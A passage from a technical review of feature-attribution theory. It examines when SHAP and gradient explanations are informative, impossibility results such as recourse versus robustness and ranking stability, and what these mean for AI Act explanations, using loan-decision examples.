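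Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, criticize the use of direct interventions as a standard of truth. They argue that tests based on altered inputs may merely favor explanation methods that alter inputs in the same way, and that such inputs are often unrealistic. They prefer to check how well a method's top-ranked features predict the model's output on real data. Dhawan's middle row supports the first objection, since the choice of replacement determined which scores looked accurate. But a loan applicant who asks what would happen at a higher income is asking about an intervention, and the model's output at that income is the right answer.

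### Smaller changes to the inputs

Few recent studies test changing a model's inputs without replacing them, which is the case closest to the theorem. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shifted each input of a transformer by one standard deviation and found that the average effect on predictions correlated strongly with gradient-based attributions, more so when the data followed linear rules. This fits the earlier experiments, in which gradients did better on tabular data. However, an average effect can hide opposite responses in individual cases.

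For SHAP, the closest evidence is an experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) on a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. The experiment gave two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the features and their SHAP values, and had them predict which way the forecast would move when a feature changed. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The experiment had no condition without SHAP values, so it is unclear how much they helped. A language model may well be able to infer without them that high consumption last week tends to raise this week's forecast.

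## How simple must a model be before an attribution is informative?

SHAP scores usually determine the slopes of a linear model exactly, but they guarantee nothing about local behaviour once the model class is as rich as neural networks. Most models that people want to explain lie between these extremes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*) examines how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Its results cover gradients as well as SHAP, and they hold regardless of which question the user has in mind.

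### Which models remain possible

Suppose a user considers every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ possible. Seeing the prediction $f(x)$ leaves only the models that make the same prediction:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{predict}} = \{ g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x) \}$$

An explanation $E(f,x)$, such as a list of attribution scores, leaves only those that would also have received the same explanation:

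$$\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{explain}} = \{ g \in \mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{predict}} : E(g,x) = E(f,x) \}$$

If the two sets are equal, the explanation is trivial. For example, if a bank explains a predicted risk of 0.20 by repeating that number, the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model but trivial. Listing the applicant's largest debts without running the model is also a trivial explanation.

However, an attribution can rule out some models and still reveal very little. A decision tree of depth 3 applies at most three yes-or-no tests to an input, such as whether income exceeds $50,000, and returns a fixed number for each combination of results. Its gradient is zero everywhere except exactly at a threshold, where it doesn't exist. A gradient of zero therefore excludes only the trees with a threshold at exactly the applicant's income. For each excluded tree, a nearly identical one with its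 threshold a cent away remains possible.

Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw $n$ inputs from the data distribution and toss a coin for each one to label it +1 or −1. Then choose the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, and take the average of label times output. The complexity is the expected value of that average:

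$$R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \big(\sigma_1\, g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n\, g(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of functions, $x_i$ are the random inputs and $\sigma_i$ their labels. The labels are unrelated to real outcomes and serve only to measure how flexible the set is. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a complexity of 1 means that the set can fit practically any labels perfectly. A single function has complexity 0, because coin-toss labels agree with it as much as they disagree on average.

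An explanation is informative if it lowers this number:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{predict}})$$

Suppose the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, and the user learns that the output at $x = 0$ is 0. With one random point, the best line has slope 1 or −1, depending on the label, and its agreement with the label equals the point's distance from 0. This distance averages 1/2, so the complexity is 1/2. The gradient then leaves only one possible line, so the complexity falls to 0.

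For the trees of depth 3, the complexity doesn't change. If an excluded tree fits the labelled points well, we can shift its cut slightly without crossing any of them, and the shifted tree fits just as well.

As in the hypothesis tests of Bilodeau and colleagues, whether an attribution is informative depends on the model class. Gradients are uninformative on the class of all polynomials but informative on polynomials with limited degree and coefficients. On a class of linear functions that all have the same known slope, gradients are trivial because the user already knows the slope.

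### Gradients need a limit on curvature

Proposition 4 of Günther and colleagues covers all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The gradient is uninformative on this class for every number of points $n$.

To prove this, take $n$ random points with any labels, and a function that makes the right prediction at $x$ and fits the labels as well as possible. None of the points coincides with $x$, so some small region around $x$ contains none of them. Inside that region, we can replace the function with one that has the required gradient and join the two smoothly. The new function has the same outputs at all $n$ points, so requiring it to match the gradient doesn't worsen the fit. Seeing gradients at more inputs doesn't help either, because we can make the same change around each of them.

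The class doesn't have to be this wild for the argument to work. Proposition 3 reaches the same conclusion for differentiable functions that stay within some small distance of a straight line. A loan model of this kind is

$$f(z) = 0.20 - 0.01\,(z-40) + 0.001\,\sin\big(20\,(z-40)\big)$$

where $z$ is income in thousands of dollars. The last term never changes the predicted risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and no customer would notice it. But its slope at 40 is +0.02, so the whole model has a slope of +0.01 there, even though an extra 5 thousand dollars lowers the predicted risk from 0.20 to about 0.15.

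Limiting the slope doesn't solve this, since a wiggle can be small and gentle and still point the wrong way. The slope must also be unable to change quickly. Proposition 6 assumes a bounded slope that changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, or in other words a curvature of at most $\beta$. The model then stays close to its tangent near the input:

$$\big|\, f(x+v) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot v \,\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|v\|^2$$

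On this class the gradient is informative. Suppose the model rises in some direction from $x$. With some small probability, all $n$ random points land close to $x$ in roughly that direction, and all the coins come up −1. A model with the known gradient has to rise there, so it fits these labels badly. If the gradient were unknown, the model could instead fall in that direction and fit them better. Knowing the gradient therefore reduces the expected fit.

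A developer who can't limit the curvature of the whole class can add a guarantee to the explanation instead. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius $r$ and a bound on how fast the explanation changes within that radius. Proposition 9 shows that locally stable gradients are informative on all differentiable functions with bounded slopes, although gradients alone are not.

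In the loan example, the bank might report a slope of −0.01 at 40 thousand dollars and guarantee that, within 5 thousand dollars of that income, the slope changes by at most 0.001 per thousand dollars. The slope then stays between −0.015 and −0.005 throughout that range. The applicant knows that a higher income in this range lowers the predicted risk, and that earning 5 thousand dollars more would lower it to between 0.1375 and 0.1625.

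The propositions don't require such a strong guarantee. Any finite $\beta$ makes the gradient informative, even a $\beta$ of 1 per thousand dollars. At that value, a slope of −0.01 is guaranteed to keep its sign over a change of only 10 dollars. The paper notes that its definition doesn't measure how much information an explanation carries, and it leaves open which values of $\beta$ are small enough for practical use. It cites work on image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, so a useful limit on $\beta$ need not rule out accurate models.

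### SHAP needs shallow trees

SHAP's behavior is harder to predict because its scores depend on the model's outputs far from the input $x$, so one can't simply alter the model in a small gap around $x$. But the scores also leave out a lot of information. With ten features, they give only ten equations for 1,023 unknown averages. Each average is the model's mean output when a particular set of features is held at its actual values. The full set isn't counted because its output is the prediction.

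Proposition 12 shows that SHAP is uninformative on decision trees of unlimited depth. To illustrate the proof, suppose a model computes a credit score between −1 and 1 from income alone, and the baseline is uniform from $0 to $100,000. We can work out the model's average output from one customer's SHAP score. For any ten other customers and any labels, a deep tree can give each customer the chosen label on a step one dollar wide. The ten steps cover only 0.01% of the income range, so they hardly affect the average, and a tiny adjustment elsewhere restores it exactly. The tree then has the required SHAP score and fits all ten labels.

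With more features, SHAP also uses mixed inputs that combine some of the applicant's values with baseline values. Each mixed input shares at least one exact value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, no other customer shares an exact value with the applicant, so small enough boxes around the customers contain none of the mixed inputs.

Proposition 13 extends the result to additive models whose components are deep trees, even though SHAP correctly recovers each component's contribution at the input on such models. The printed proof has a gap because it changes only one component, which can push the output above 1 or below −1 for combinations of values that none of the labelled points has. The conclusion still follows if every varying component takes its highest allowed value at points labelled +1 and its lowest at points labelled −1. Both propositions also need an exception,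 which the paper omits, for a model whose output is 1 everywhere. Its average is 1, and any other model in the class with that average can differ from it only where there are no data.

Proposition 14 shows that SHAP becomes informative when trees are limited to any fixed depth, provided $n$ is large enough. In the simplest case, the tree has a single cut. Suppose it outputs −1 for an applicant earning 20 thousand dollars and the SHAP score is also −1, so the tree's average output over the baseline is 0. Two random customers earn 60 thousand and 70 thousand dollars, with labels −1 and +1 respectively. Before seeing the score, the user could fit both labels with a cut at 65 thousand dollars. But that tree returns −1 for 65% of the baseline and +1 for the rest, so its average is −0.30. No single-cut tree with an average of 0 fits both labels, so the score has made the set of possible trees less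 flexible.

The general proof works the same way. It places the labelled points so that a tree must use all its cuts to fit them, which means the tree's average output can vary only a little. It then shows that this average differs from the one SHAP reveals.

The proof of Proposition 14 uses only the sum of the SHAP scores. By completeness, subtracting this sum from the prediction gives the model's average output. A bank could publish this average without any attribution, and the same argument would show that it is informative. The proposition is correct, but it doesn't show that the individual scores are useful.

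Proposition 10 gives another reason not to read too much into the word "informative". Under this proposition, SHAP is informative for models that are constant on each cell of a known grid, with $d$ features and $k$ intervals per feature, once the number of labelled points $n$ is at least $k^d - 1$. With ten features and ten intervals per feature, that threshold is almost ten billion points.

### Informative scores can still fail the applicant

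"Uninformative" in this framework and "no better than random guessing" in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues sound alike, but neither implies the other.

The trees with one cut show that an informative score can leave a local question unanswered. The applicant who earns 20 thousand dollars wants to know whether earning up to 10 thousand more would improve the credit score. Two of the possible trees are:

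| Cut | Output below the cut | Output above the cut | Average output | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 thousand dollars | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 25 thousand dollars | −1 | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Earning 30 thousand dollars would change nothing under the first tree but would raise the credit score from −1 to 1/3 under the second. Both trees have the same prediction and SHAP score, so no test based on the SHAP score can distinguish them better than random guessing, even though SHAP is informative on this class.

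For the class of all differentiable functions, gradients are uninformative in the sense of Rademacher complexity, yet they always correctly show whether the output is rising or falling at a feature's actual value. They don't determine whether it rises or falls over any fixed distance from that value.

The difference arises because Rademacher complexity averages over random labels and concerns the model's outputs wherever there are data, whereas the hypothesis tests consider the worst case for one feature inside one window. Günther and colleagues see an advantage in not having to specify what the user wants to know, since a negative result then covers many uses at once. This is a disadvantage for positive results, because the explanation may be informative about a question the user never asked.

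### Do gradients succeed where SHAP fails?

Bilodeau and colleagues claim that gradients always succeed at a task where complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. The task is to tell whether a model's output changes by at most $\varepsilon\delta/2$ within the window or by more than $\varepsilon\delta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a rate of change chosen in advance, and $\delta$ is the distance from the actual value to the edge of the window.

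According to Proposition 3.5, for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ for which a gradient-based test has specificity and sensitivity of 1. This requires only that each model have a gradient at $x$. But if the class contains the piecewise linear models, no test based on a complete and linear method beats random guessing on this task, according to Proposition 3.6.

The first proposition is false as it stands. Its proof uses the definition of a derivative, by which each model is nearly straight close enough to $x$. How close is close enough depends on the model, so the proof chooses $\delta$ separately for each one. A test has to work for all the models with the same $\delta$. Whatever $\delta$ we choose, the class contains both

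$$f_0(z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_1(z) = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta}\,(z - x_j)^2$$

The zero function is constant, while the parabola changes by $2\varepsilon\delta$ between $x_j$ and the edge of the window, twice what the alternative hypothesis requires. Both have a gradient of 0 at $x_j$, so the gradient can't separate them, just as SHAP can't separate two models with equal scores. The same problem can arise with a piecewise linear model, which can be flat for the first tenth of the window and steep after that.

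A limit on curvature repairs the claim. Let $s$ be the slope at the actual value and $C$ the largest change in output within the window. If the curvature is at most $\beta$, then

$$\delta\,|s| - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\delta^2 \;\le\; C \;\le\; \delta\,|s| + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\delta^2$$

Under the null hypothesis $C$ is at most $\varepsilon\delta/2$, so $|s|$ is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \beta\delta/2$. Under the alternative $C$ exceeds $\varepsilon\delta$, so $|s|$ exceeds $\varepsilon - \beta\delta/2$. The two ranges don't overlap if

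$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

and a test that rejects the null hypothesis when $|s| > 3\varepsilon/4$ is then right about every model in both sets.

If the slope of the loan model changes by at most 0.001 per thousand dollars, and the applicant chooses $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gradient is reliable for windows of up to 5 thousand dollars on either side. At that width, it separates models whose predicted risk changes by at most 2.5 percentage points from those whose predicted risk changes by more than 5. For a window twice as wide, the slope could change at most half as fast.

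SHAP can still fail on exactly this class. Put the baseline at 60 thousand dollars and compare a model that always predicts 0.20 with

$$f(z) = 0.20 + 0.01\,(z-40) - 0.0005\,(z-40)^2$$

The slope of this curve changes by 0.001 per thousand dollars, which is within the limit. Below 35 thousand dollars, the curve can level off gradually to keep the predicted risk above zero. It predicts 0.20 at both 40 and 60 thousand dollars, so every complete and linear method gives income a score of 0, the same as for the constant model. But at 35 thousand dollars it predicts 0.1375, more than six percentage points lower. The gradient at 40 is 0.01 for the curve and 0 for the constant, so the test with threshold 0.0075 classifies both models correctly. The same construction works whenever the baseline is a single value at least $2\varepsilon/\beta$ away from the input.

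The original claim also holds for a simpler class, in which every model is straight inside the window and may bend only outside it. The gradient then completely determines the model's behaviour in the window. The impossibility theorem still applies to complete and linear methods, because its counterexamples for sloping and flat behaviour bend only at the edges of the window or beyond.

### On nearly straight models the methods converge

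The curve in the loan example scores 0 because the baseline is 20 thousand dollars away, far enough for the slope to reverse. With the baseline at 50 thousand dollars and the same limit on curvature, a model that depends on income alone must satisfy

$$\big|\,\Phi - s\,(40 - 50)\,\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{0.001}{2}\cdot 10^2 = 0.05$$

where $\Phi$ is the score for income. A score of +0.10 therefore implies a slope between −0.015 and −0.005 at the applicant's income. The kinked loan model from the original counterexample, which has this score but rises, is impossible under such a limit. The score settles the direction whenever it is larger in size than half the curvature limit times the squared distance to the baseline.

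*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves a general result of this kind for twice differentiable models with any number of features. It assumes a single baseline input $x'$, completeness, linearity for combinations of whole models, and a score of zero for features with no influence anywhere. The proof writes the model as its tangent plane at the input plus a remainder $R$. The axioms fix the scores of the tangent plane, which leaves

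$$\Phi(f,x) = \nabla f(x)\odot(x-x') + \Phi(R,x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature's slope multiplies its own distance from the baseline. If all features lie between 0 and 1, Theorem 2.1 bounds the second term:

$$\|\Phi(R,x)\| \;\le\; \frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $M$ is the model's maximum curvature. $L$ limits how much the list of scores can change when the model's output changes by at most one unit everywhere. When a model has very low curvature, every method that satisfies these conditions gives almost the same scores. A user can then recover each slope by dividing the score by the distance.

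How simple a model must be depends heavily on the number of features. A single SHAP score changes by at most 2 when the output changes by at most 1, so $L$ is at most $2\sqrt{d}$ and the bound becomes $d^{3/2}M$. The bound is about 32 times the curvature for ten features and almost 22,000 times the curvature for a 784-pixel image.

Integrated gradients don't satisfy the condition on $L$ when there are two or more features. The function $\eta\sin(K(x_1-x_2))$ never exceeds a tiny $\eta$, but its slopes on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are $\eta K$ and $-\eta K$, so increasing $K$ makes the scores arbitrarily large. The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Along the straight path, the slope differs from the slope at the input by at most $M$ times the distance from the input, and averaging this difference bounds the total error by $dM/2$.

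The paper also argues that the theorem extends to ReLU networks, by smoothing their kinks and then reducing the smoothing to zero. This extension is much less convincing as a guarantee, because the curvature at the kinks grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, and so does the bound. The flat model among the three functions with a score of 1 is a small ReLU network. Its slope at the input is 0, so multiplying slope by distance gives 0 instead of 1.

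This result gives users with a local question a reason to prefer the gradient. When SHAP is used to estimate the slope, its error grows with the distance to the baseline, and the gradient has no such error. The paper that proves the theorem instead concludes that the usual axioms are too restrictive, and its own framework keeps only linearity.

### Stability guarantees and the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people affected by automated decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations. Günther and colleagues argue that users can deduce nothing tangible from current explanation methods unless a developer asserts that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. They find it hard to imagine such methods being appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, and they name the AI Act.

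Even on deep trees, the SHAP scores and the prediction give the model's exact average output, which a loan officer can use to compare an applicant with the reference population, so "nothing tangible" is too strong. But the practical advice is sound, because an applicant who wants to change the decision needs to know what happens at other inputs. A low Rademacher complexity wouldn't meet that need either, and the paper treats informativeness as necessary rather than sufficient.

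Their results on other kinds of explanation suggest what to add. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 45 thousand dollars and debts above 10 thousand", that outlines a box of inputs that mostly get the same decision. The rule is informative even on trees of unlimited depth if it holds for every input in the box, but not if it allows exceptions, because a deep tree can place the exceptions exactly where the labelled points are. Similarly, on rich classes, naming one input that would get a different decision is uninformative unless the explanation also guarantees that no closer input would.

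*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by proposing that providers issue each explanation with a card that states, in ordinary language, where the explanation remains valid and which conclusions it doesn't support. The paper presents the cards as a possible way to meet some of the AI Act's transparency and explanation duties. This position is more hopeful than the 2025 paper's, but it concerns explanations with added guarantees.

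One of its examples shows why the guarantees matter. A bank tells a 32-year-old applicant with 4,000 dollars in her account that she would get the loan if she had 14,000. She can save 5,000 dollars a year, so she will be 34 when she reapplies. The bank's statement applied only to a 32-year-old with exactly 14,000 dollars, so a complex model might reject her because she is 34, or because she has saved 15,000 dollars.

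The paper then builds a card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. It also says that saving more would do no harm, that the advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in job or number of dependants could alter the decision. The card for SHAP, in a medical example, combines several explanations with information about how stable they are and whether the scores are connected to the prediction at all. According to the paper, they can be connected only if the model has no strong interactions.

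The recipient still has to trust the provider's guarantee. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed for an outside auditor, or a group of users who pool what they receive, to check whether a provider's decisions and explanations are consistent. A bank that uses a small decision tree can avoid much of this difficulty by showing the auditor the tree, since the regions on the card follow from its cuts. If the bank uses a neural network instead, it has to establish the curvature limit or the region of stability in some other way.

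## Which other desirable properties of attributions have been proved incompatible?

The random-guessing theorem and the results on informativeness concern a user who sees the scores but not the model. Other theorems show that attributions can't combine certain properties even if the person computing them knows the model completely and can use any method. Four of these theorems rule out combinations that people often ask for, such as advice that is both correct for every applicant and similar for similar applicants.

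### Completeness conflicts with constant scores on a linear piece

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the output is

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

with a fixed list of slopes $w$ and a fixed intercept $b$. A small change therefore has the same effect at every input in a region, so one might expect the scores to be the same throughout the region too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, turn this expectation into a requirement called weak dependence. Within a region, the scores must be constant and depend only on that region's $w$ and $b$. The gradient satisfies weak dependence because its scores are the slopes.

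For a piecewise-linear model, attribution scores can't both be constant within each linear region and satisfy completeness. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. If the scores are constant within a region, so is their sum. But the output changes within the region unless all the slopes are zero, and completeness requires the sum to change with it.

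Srinivas and Fleuret prove something stronger, because they use "complete" in a broader sense. They require only that some fixed rule $r$ recovers the output from the scores and the input:

$$r\big(\Phi(f,x),\,x\big) = f(x) \quad \text{for every model } f \text{ and input } x$$

The scores no longer have to add up to a particular value. For example, if every model were of the form $w\cdot x$, the gradient would meet the requirement, because multiplying each slope by its input feature and adding the results gives the model's output.

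The proof works by counting parameters. With $p$ features, the linear function in a region has $p$ slopes and one intercept. If the scores are constant in the region and still let us recover the output at each of its inputs, they determine all $p+1$ parameters, but there are only $p$ scores. With one feature, for instance, the models $x$ and $x+5$ both have a gradient of 1, so no rule can recover both models' outputs from the gradient.

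The counting argument requires the scores to vary continuously with the slopes and the intercept, a condition the printed proof omits. Without it, a single score could encode two numbers by alternating their digits, so that a slope of 2.5 and an intercept of 1.3 becomes 21.53. Nobody would want such a score, so the condition excludes nothing useful in practice.

A baseline helps only if it lies in the same region as the input. The intercept then cancels, and the gradient is enough to recover the difference in output. The gradient is also enough for ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum), because all the intercepts are zero.

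Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function whose slopes are (1, 3) when both features are at most 1 and (3, 1) when both are above 1. With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The ranking reverses even though all three inputs lie in the same region, where $x_1$ has three times the effect of $x_2$. The function jumps to 0 when only one feature is above 1, which a ReLU network can't do, but the same reversal occurs for the continuous function $x_1 + 3\min(x_2, 1)$. Any complete and linear method gives this function scores of (2, 3) at (2, 2) and (4, 3) at (4, 4), even though $x_2$ has no local effect at either input.

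Srinivas and Fleuret call such scores counter-intuitive. But the reversal is correct as a comparison with the baseline, because moving from (2, 2) to (4, 4) doubles the part of the output that comes from $x_1$.

Their way out is to give scores to the bias terms as well as the features. For a ReLU network with biases $\beta$,

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)\cdot x + \nabla_\beta f(x)\cdot \beta$$

If a network has no biases, scaling its input scales its output by the same factor, which implies $f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)\cdot x$. A bias acts like the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, so the same identity holds for a network with biases once we add a term for each bias.

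The function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ has two biases, both equal to 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input contributes 0. The outer bias contributes 1 and the inner bias contributes 0, and the three contributions sum to the output of 1. At $x = 0.5$ the input contributes 0.5, the outer bias 1 and the inner bias −1, which add up to the output of 0.5. The slope and the two bias terms stay the same for all inputs between 0 and 1, so this representation has both properties.

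The way the total is divided among the biases depends on how the network is written. For inputs above zero, $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$ is the same function, but at $x = 0.5$ its biases contribute nothing, instead of 1 and −1. The function itself determines only the sum of the bias terms, which is the intercept $b$. Reporting the slopes and the intercept would therefore satisfy both properties, and would add only one number to the slopes.

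For image models, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the slopes and bias terms into a picture with one score per pixel, which they call FullGrad. In their test on ImageNet photographs, blacking out the pixels with the lowest FullGrad scores changed the output less than blacking out the pixels scored lowest by the other methods they compared. They acknowledge that this picture can't have both properties, because it again has only one score per feature.

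### Correct recourse conflicts with continuity

Researchers often want explanations to be robust, meaning that a small change in the input changes the scores only slightly. Two nearly identical applicants would then get nearly the same advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can guarantee both robustness and useful advice for every model.

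They assume that a user at $x$ can change the input by a distance of at most $\delta$ and wants a certain improvement in the decision. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards some input $y$ that is within reach and brings that improvement:

$$\Phi(f,x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0$$

This requirement is lenient because the scores can have any size, any successful $y$ is acceptable, and the scores are unrestricted when no successful $y$ is within reach. Robustness means that $\Phi(f,x)$ is continuous in $x$.

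Suppose a bank approves loans of up to 10 thousand dollars, which need no collateral, and loans of at least 18 thousand, which are secured on a house. It rejects every request in between. A model with this behaviour is

$$f(z) = |z - 14| - 4$$

where $z$ is the requested amount in thousands of dollars and the bank approves if $f(z) \ge 0$. Rejected applicants are willing to change their request by up to 5 thousand dollars.

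Rejected applicants who requested at most 15 thousand can get a loan by asking for less, and those who requested at least 13 thousand can get one by asking for more. So the score has to be negative below 13 thousand and positive above 15 thousand. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. But a score of zero is not allowed there, because every applicant in that range could get a loan by changing the amount in either direction.

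The proof of the general theorem uses a function of the same shape. For any $\delta$, and any measure of success that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, Fokkema and colleagues build a continuous function with one value in the middle and another on both sides. They exclude only trivial cases, such as users who are already satisfied. They extend the result to many features by letting the function vary along a single line.

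Existing methods fail on the loan model in different ways:

- The gradient is −1 below 14 and +1 above it. This always points towards an approved amount, but it jumps at 14, where the gradient doesn't exist.
- SmoothGrad replaces the jump by a gradual transition. At 14 it averages equal amounts of −1 and +1, so it gives a score of zero to an applicant who could succeed either way.
- Integrated gradients and SHAP, with a baseline of 10 thousand dollars, give the score $f(z) - f(10)$, which is continuous but negative for every rejected applicant. Someone who requested 17 thousand would conclude that they should ask for less, although only asking for more can succeed.

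Integrated gradients can also be discontinuous. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0), moving the input from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) changes the scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Fokkema and colleagues describe the method as always continuous, which is true for a continuous model with one feature but not in general.

The conflict also depends on how much applicants can change the request. If they can change it by less than 4 thousand dollars, those in the middle of the rejected range have no recourse, and the score may pass through zero there. If they can change it by 8 thousand or more, every rejected applicant can get approved by asking for less, and a constant negative score has both properties. The conflict is unavoidable only when $\delta$ is at least half the width of the rejected range but less than the whole width.

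The problem can also arise without an odd lending policy. Fokkema and colleagues consider a program that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. When the two are equally bright, making either one lighter would help, but the gradient is zero for every pixel. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME also gave flat maps for such a picture. Following a flat map makes the whole picture lighter or darker, or leaves it unchanged, so the contrast stays the same.

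Both properties are possible for some models. If the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, each rejected applicant has exactly one nearest approved input. This nearest input changes continuously with the applicant's features, so the direction towards it is a robust and correct explanation. Linear models have convex approval sets, but adding a single squared feature can make them non-convex.

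One could also tolerate the jump, since it happens at only one requested amount. Applicants who ask for 13,900 and 14,100 dollars would then get opposite advice, and anyone asking for close to 14,000 dollars would get the opposite advice if they asked for a slightly different amount. Fokkema and colleagues give recourse priority over robustness, which seems right, because smoothly varying advice is of little use if following it doesn't get the applicant the loan.

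A better solution is to return a set of attributions instead of one. The bank would tell applicants below 13 thousand dollars to ask for less, those above 15 thousand to ask for more, and those in between that either would work. The set still changes abruptly at 13 and 15 thousand, where an option appears or disappears. But applicants on either side of each change share an option, so nobody gets advice that contradicts a close neighbour's. Fokkema and colleagues only sketch this idea and leave open which definition of continuity for sets is right.

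### A good fit in one neighbourhood can fail in another

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that SHAP, integrated gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and three other methods all fit a simple model to the original one, as LIME does. Each finds the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\;\ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

where $Z$ is a distribution of changes $\xi$ to the input, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ after such a change. The methods differ in $Z$, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in $\ell$. SmoothGrad adds small random noise to the input. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, shrinks the whole input towards zero. SHAP switches random sets of features off.

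The gradient and integrated gradients disagree about $1 - \max(0,1-x)$ at $x = 2$ because the gradient describes only a tiny region around 2, while integrated gradients describes the whole interval from 0 to 2.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple models, such as all linear functions. The distance of $f$ from this class is the worst error of the best simple model:

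$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\,\max_{x'}\;\ell(f,g,x')$$

The maximum runs over all inputs $x'$. By the theorem, however well an explanation $g^*$ fits in its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of $x$ is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$.

To prove this, we take the input where $g^*$ has its largest error. That error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ because, by the definition of $d$, no simple model has a smaller worst-case error. The straight line from $x$ to that input is a neighbourhood in which $g^*$ fails.

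For the function above, let the inputs run from 0 to 4 and measure error by the absolute difference. The constant 1 is a perfect explanation near $x = 2$, but it is wrong by 1 at $x = 0$. The best line for the whole range is $0.375 + 0.25x$, whose largest error is 0.375, at $x = 0$, 1 and 4. So $d(f,\mathcal{G}) = 0.375$, and every linear explanation is wrong by at least that much somewhere in the range.

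The theorem rules out an explanation that is accurate wherever it is applied, unless $d(f,\mathcal{G}) = 0$. For linear explanations, this means that the model must be linear or arbitrarily close to linear. The theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails anywhere near the input it explains, because the second neighbourhood may extend to the far end of the input space. A loan applicant who asks only about incomes between 35 and 45 thousand dollars is unaffected if the explanation is wrong at 90 thousand.

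Han and colleagues also tested the methods on a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features with the lowest scores and measured how much the output changed, since altering unimportant features should have little effect. When they set these features to zero, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and two related methods did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. In Dhawan's experiments on the fruit fly network, scores also did better when their baseline matched the intervention.

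The solution is to specify the neighbourhood first and then fit the explanation there. For the loan applicant, this means fitting a line to the model's outputs for incomes between 35 and 45 thousand dollars. Even the best line can fit poorly. If the predicted risk rises up to 40 thousand and then falls equally fast, the best line is flat, and the applicant could tell that income matters only from the line's error. Such an explanation should therefore include its error.

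Han and colleagues propose choosing among existing methods by whether they exactly recover a model that is itself simple. On a linear model with continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues count this against the latter two, but the objection is weak because dividing by the feature's value usually recovers the weight.

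### Rankings can't be faithful, stable and complete

Many users look only at which features rank highest, often by the average absolute SHAP value over a whole dataset. *The Attribution Impossibility* concerns what happens to such rankings when someone retrains the model. It defines three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher importance score in that model.
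- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with scores that sum to the output.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which $j$ has the higher score and another in which $k$ does. The paper calls this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

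Suppose a ranking had all three properties. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it also ranks $j$ above $k$ for the model in which $k$ scores higher. But to be faithful to that model, it must rank $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction.

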